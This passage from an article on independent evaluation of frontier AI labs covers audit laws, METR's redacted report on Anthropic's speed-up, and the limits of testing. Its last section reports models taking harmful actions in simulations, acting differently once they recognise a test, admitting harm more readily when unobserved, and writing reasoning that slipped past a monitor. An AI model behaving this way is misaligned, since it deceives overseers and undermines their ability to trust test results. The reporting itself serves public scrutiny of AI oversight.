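Evaluators also need employees who feel free to talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but even if OpenAI's reasons were good, the dismissals may lead employees to say less to evaluators.

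The White House accord of 29 September adds little power to these inspections. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia voluntarily agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports, but each company can decide whom to hire and what to show them. The accord makes refusing an evaluation more embarrassing, and OpenAI cited it when announcing its November agreements.

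A law can require a company to allow inspections. Under the EU's AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint experts to do it, and can demand access to the model and its source code. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act applies to models on the EU market, and OpenAI never meant to release the main model in the Hugging Face attack.

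American states have also taken up audits, with Illinois's SB 315 and California's registry of auditors. A company that must have an audit can't simply keep inspectors out. But if it can choose and pay the auditor, it has a reason to look for a lenient one. A registry helps only if the state is willing to remove lenient auditors.

### An inspection that readers had to take on trust

METR's report of 5 November on Anthropic is the best example so far of what deep access can add. Anthropic let METR study its internal data from 12 August to 29 October, in a project separate from the embedded evaluators' work and from METR's investigation of the hacking incidents. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's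 use of AI in its own research, but that estimate is also very uncertain.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* points out that Amodei had called for the industry to slow down while METR was still at work. He hadn't promised that Anthropic would slow down alone, so he didn't break his word. But an outsider who judged the company by his essay would not have known that it was speeding up this much. Released models gave only a partial picture, but METR could also count the unreleased ones. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that people who looked only at public models could still argue that there had been a single jump and no lasting change of pace.

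Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat, he said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster, which would increase the danger.

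His second reason is serious, and it is also convenient for a company with rivals. Readers can't tell how much of the missing evidence was dangerous and how much was only commercially valuable. They now have to take METR's word, instead of Anthropic's, for how fast Anthropic is moving.

METR can't enforce anything either. Cotra, after reading her colleagues' report, thought Anthropic had already crossed its Responsible Scaling Policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". But Anthropic judges its own compliance, and McCandlish said the company would publish its own analysis.

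### What a passed test leaves open

Dangerous behaviour can be rare enough for a thorough inspector to miss. If somebody had picked 1,000 of Anthropic's 141,006 runs at random, the chance of including at least one of the six bad ones would have been

1 − (1 − 1,000/141,006)⁶ ≈ 4%.

With 10,000 runs, the chance of finding an incident would still have been only about 36%. An inspector can do better by searching for suspicious signs, but has to know what to look for. Anthropic's first such search missed the January incident.

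Test results also depend on the set-up. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. This is reassuring about ChatGPT, but a test of the product could have missed how the same model behaved inside the company. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative beyond the specific settings of the test.

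Models may also behave differently when they appear to recognise a test. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted this way only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated. They might be more careful with real targets, or they might justify the same action by claiming that those are simulated too. Asking a model about its actions does not solve this problem, because Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when the researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. Its written reasoning also led one of Anthropic's new monitoring programs to find nothing wrong.

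Even an accurate verdict applies only to the models the inspectors examined. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. If OpenAI works at a similar pace, it will have finished several more by the end of Apollo's four months.
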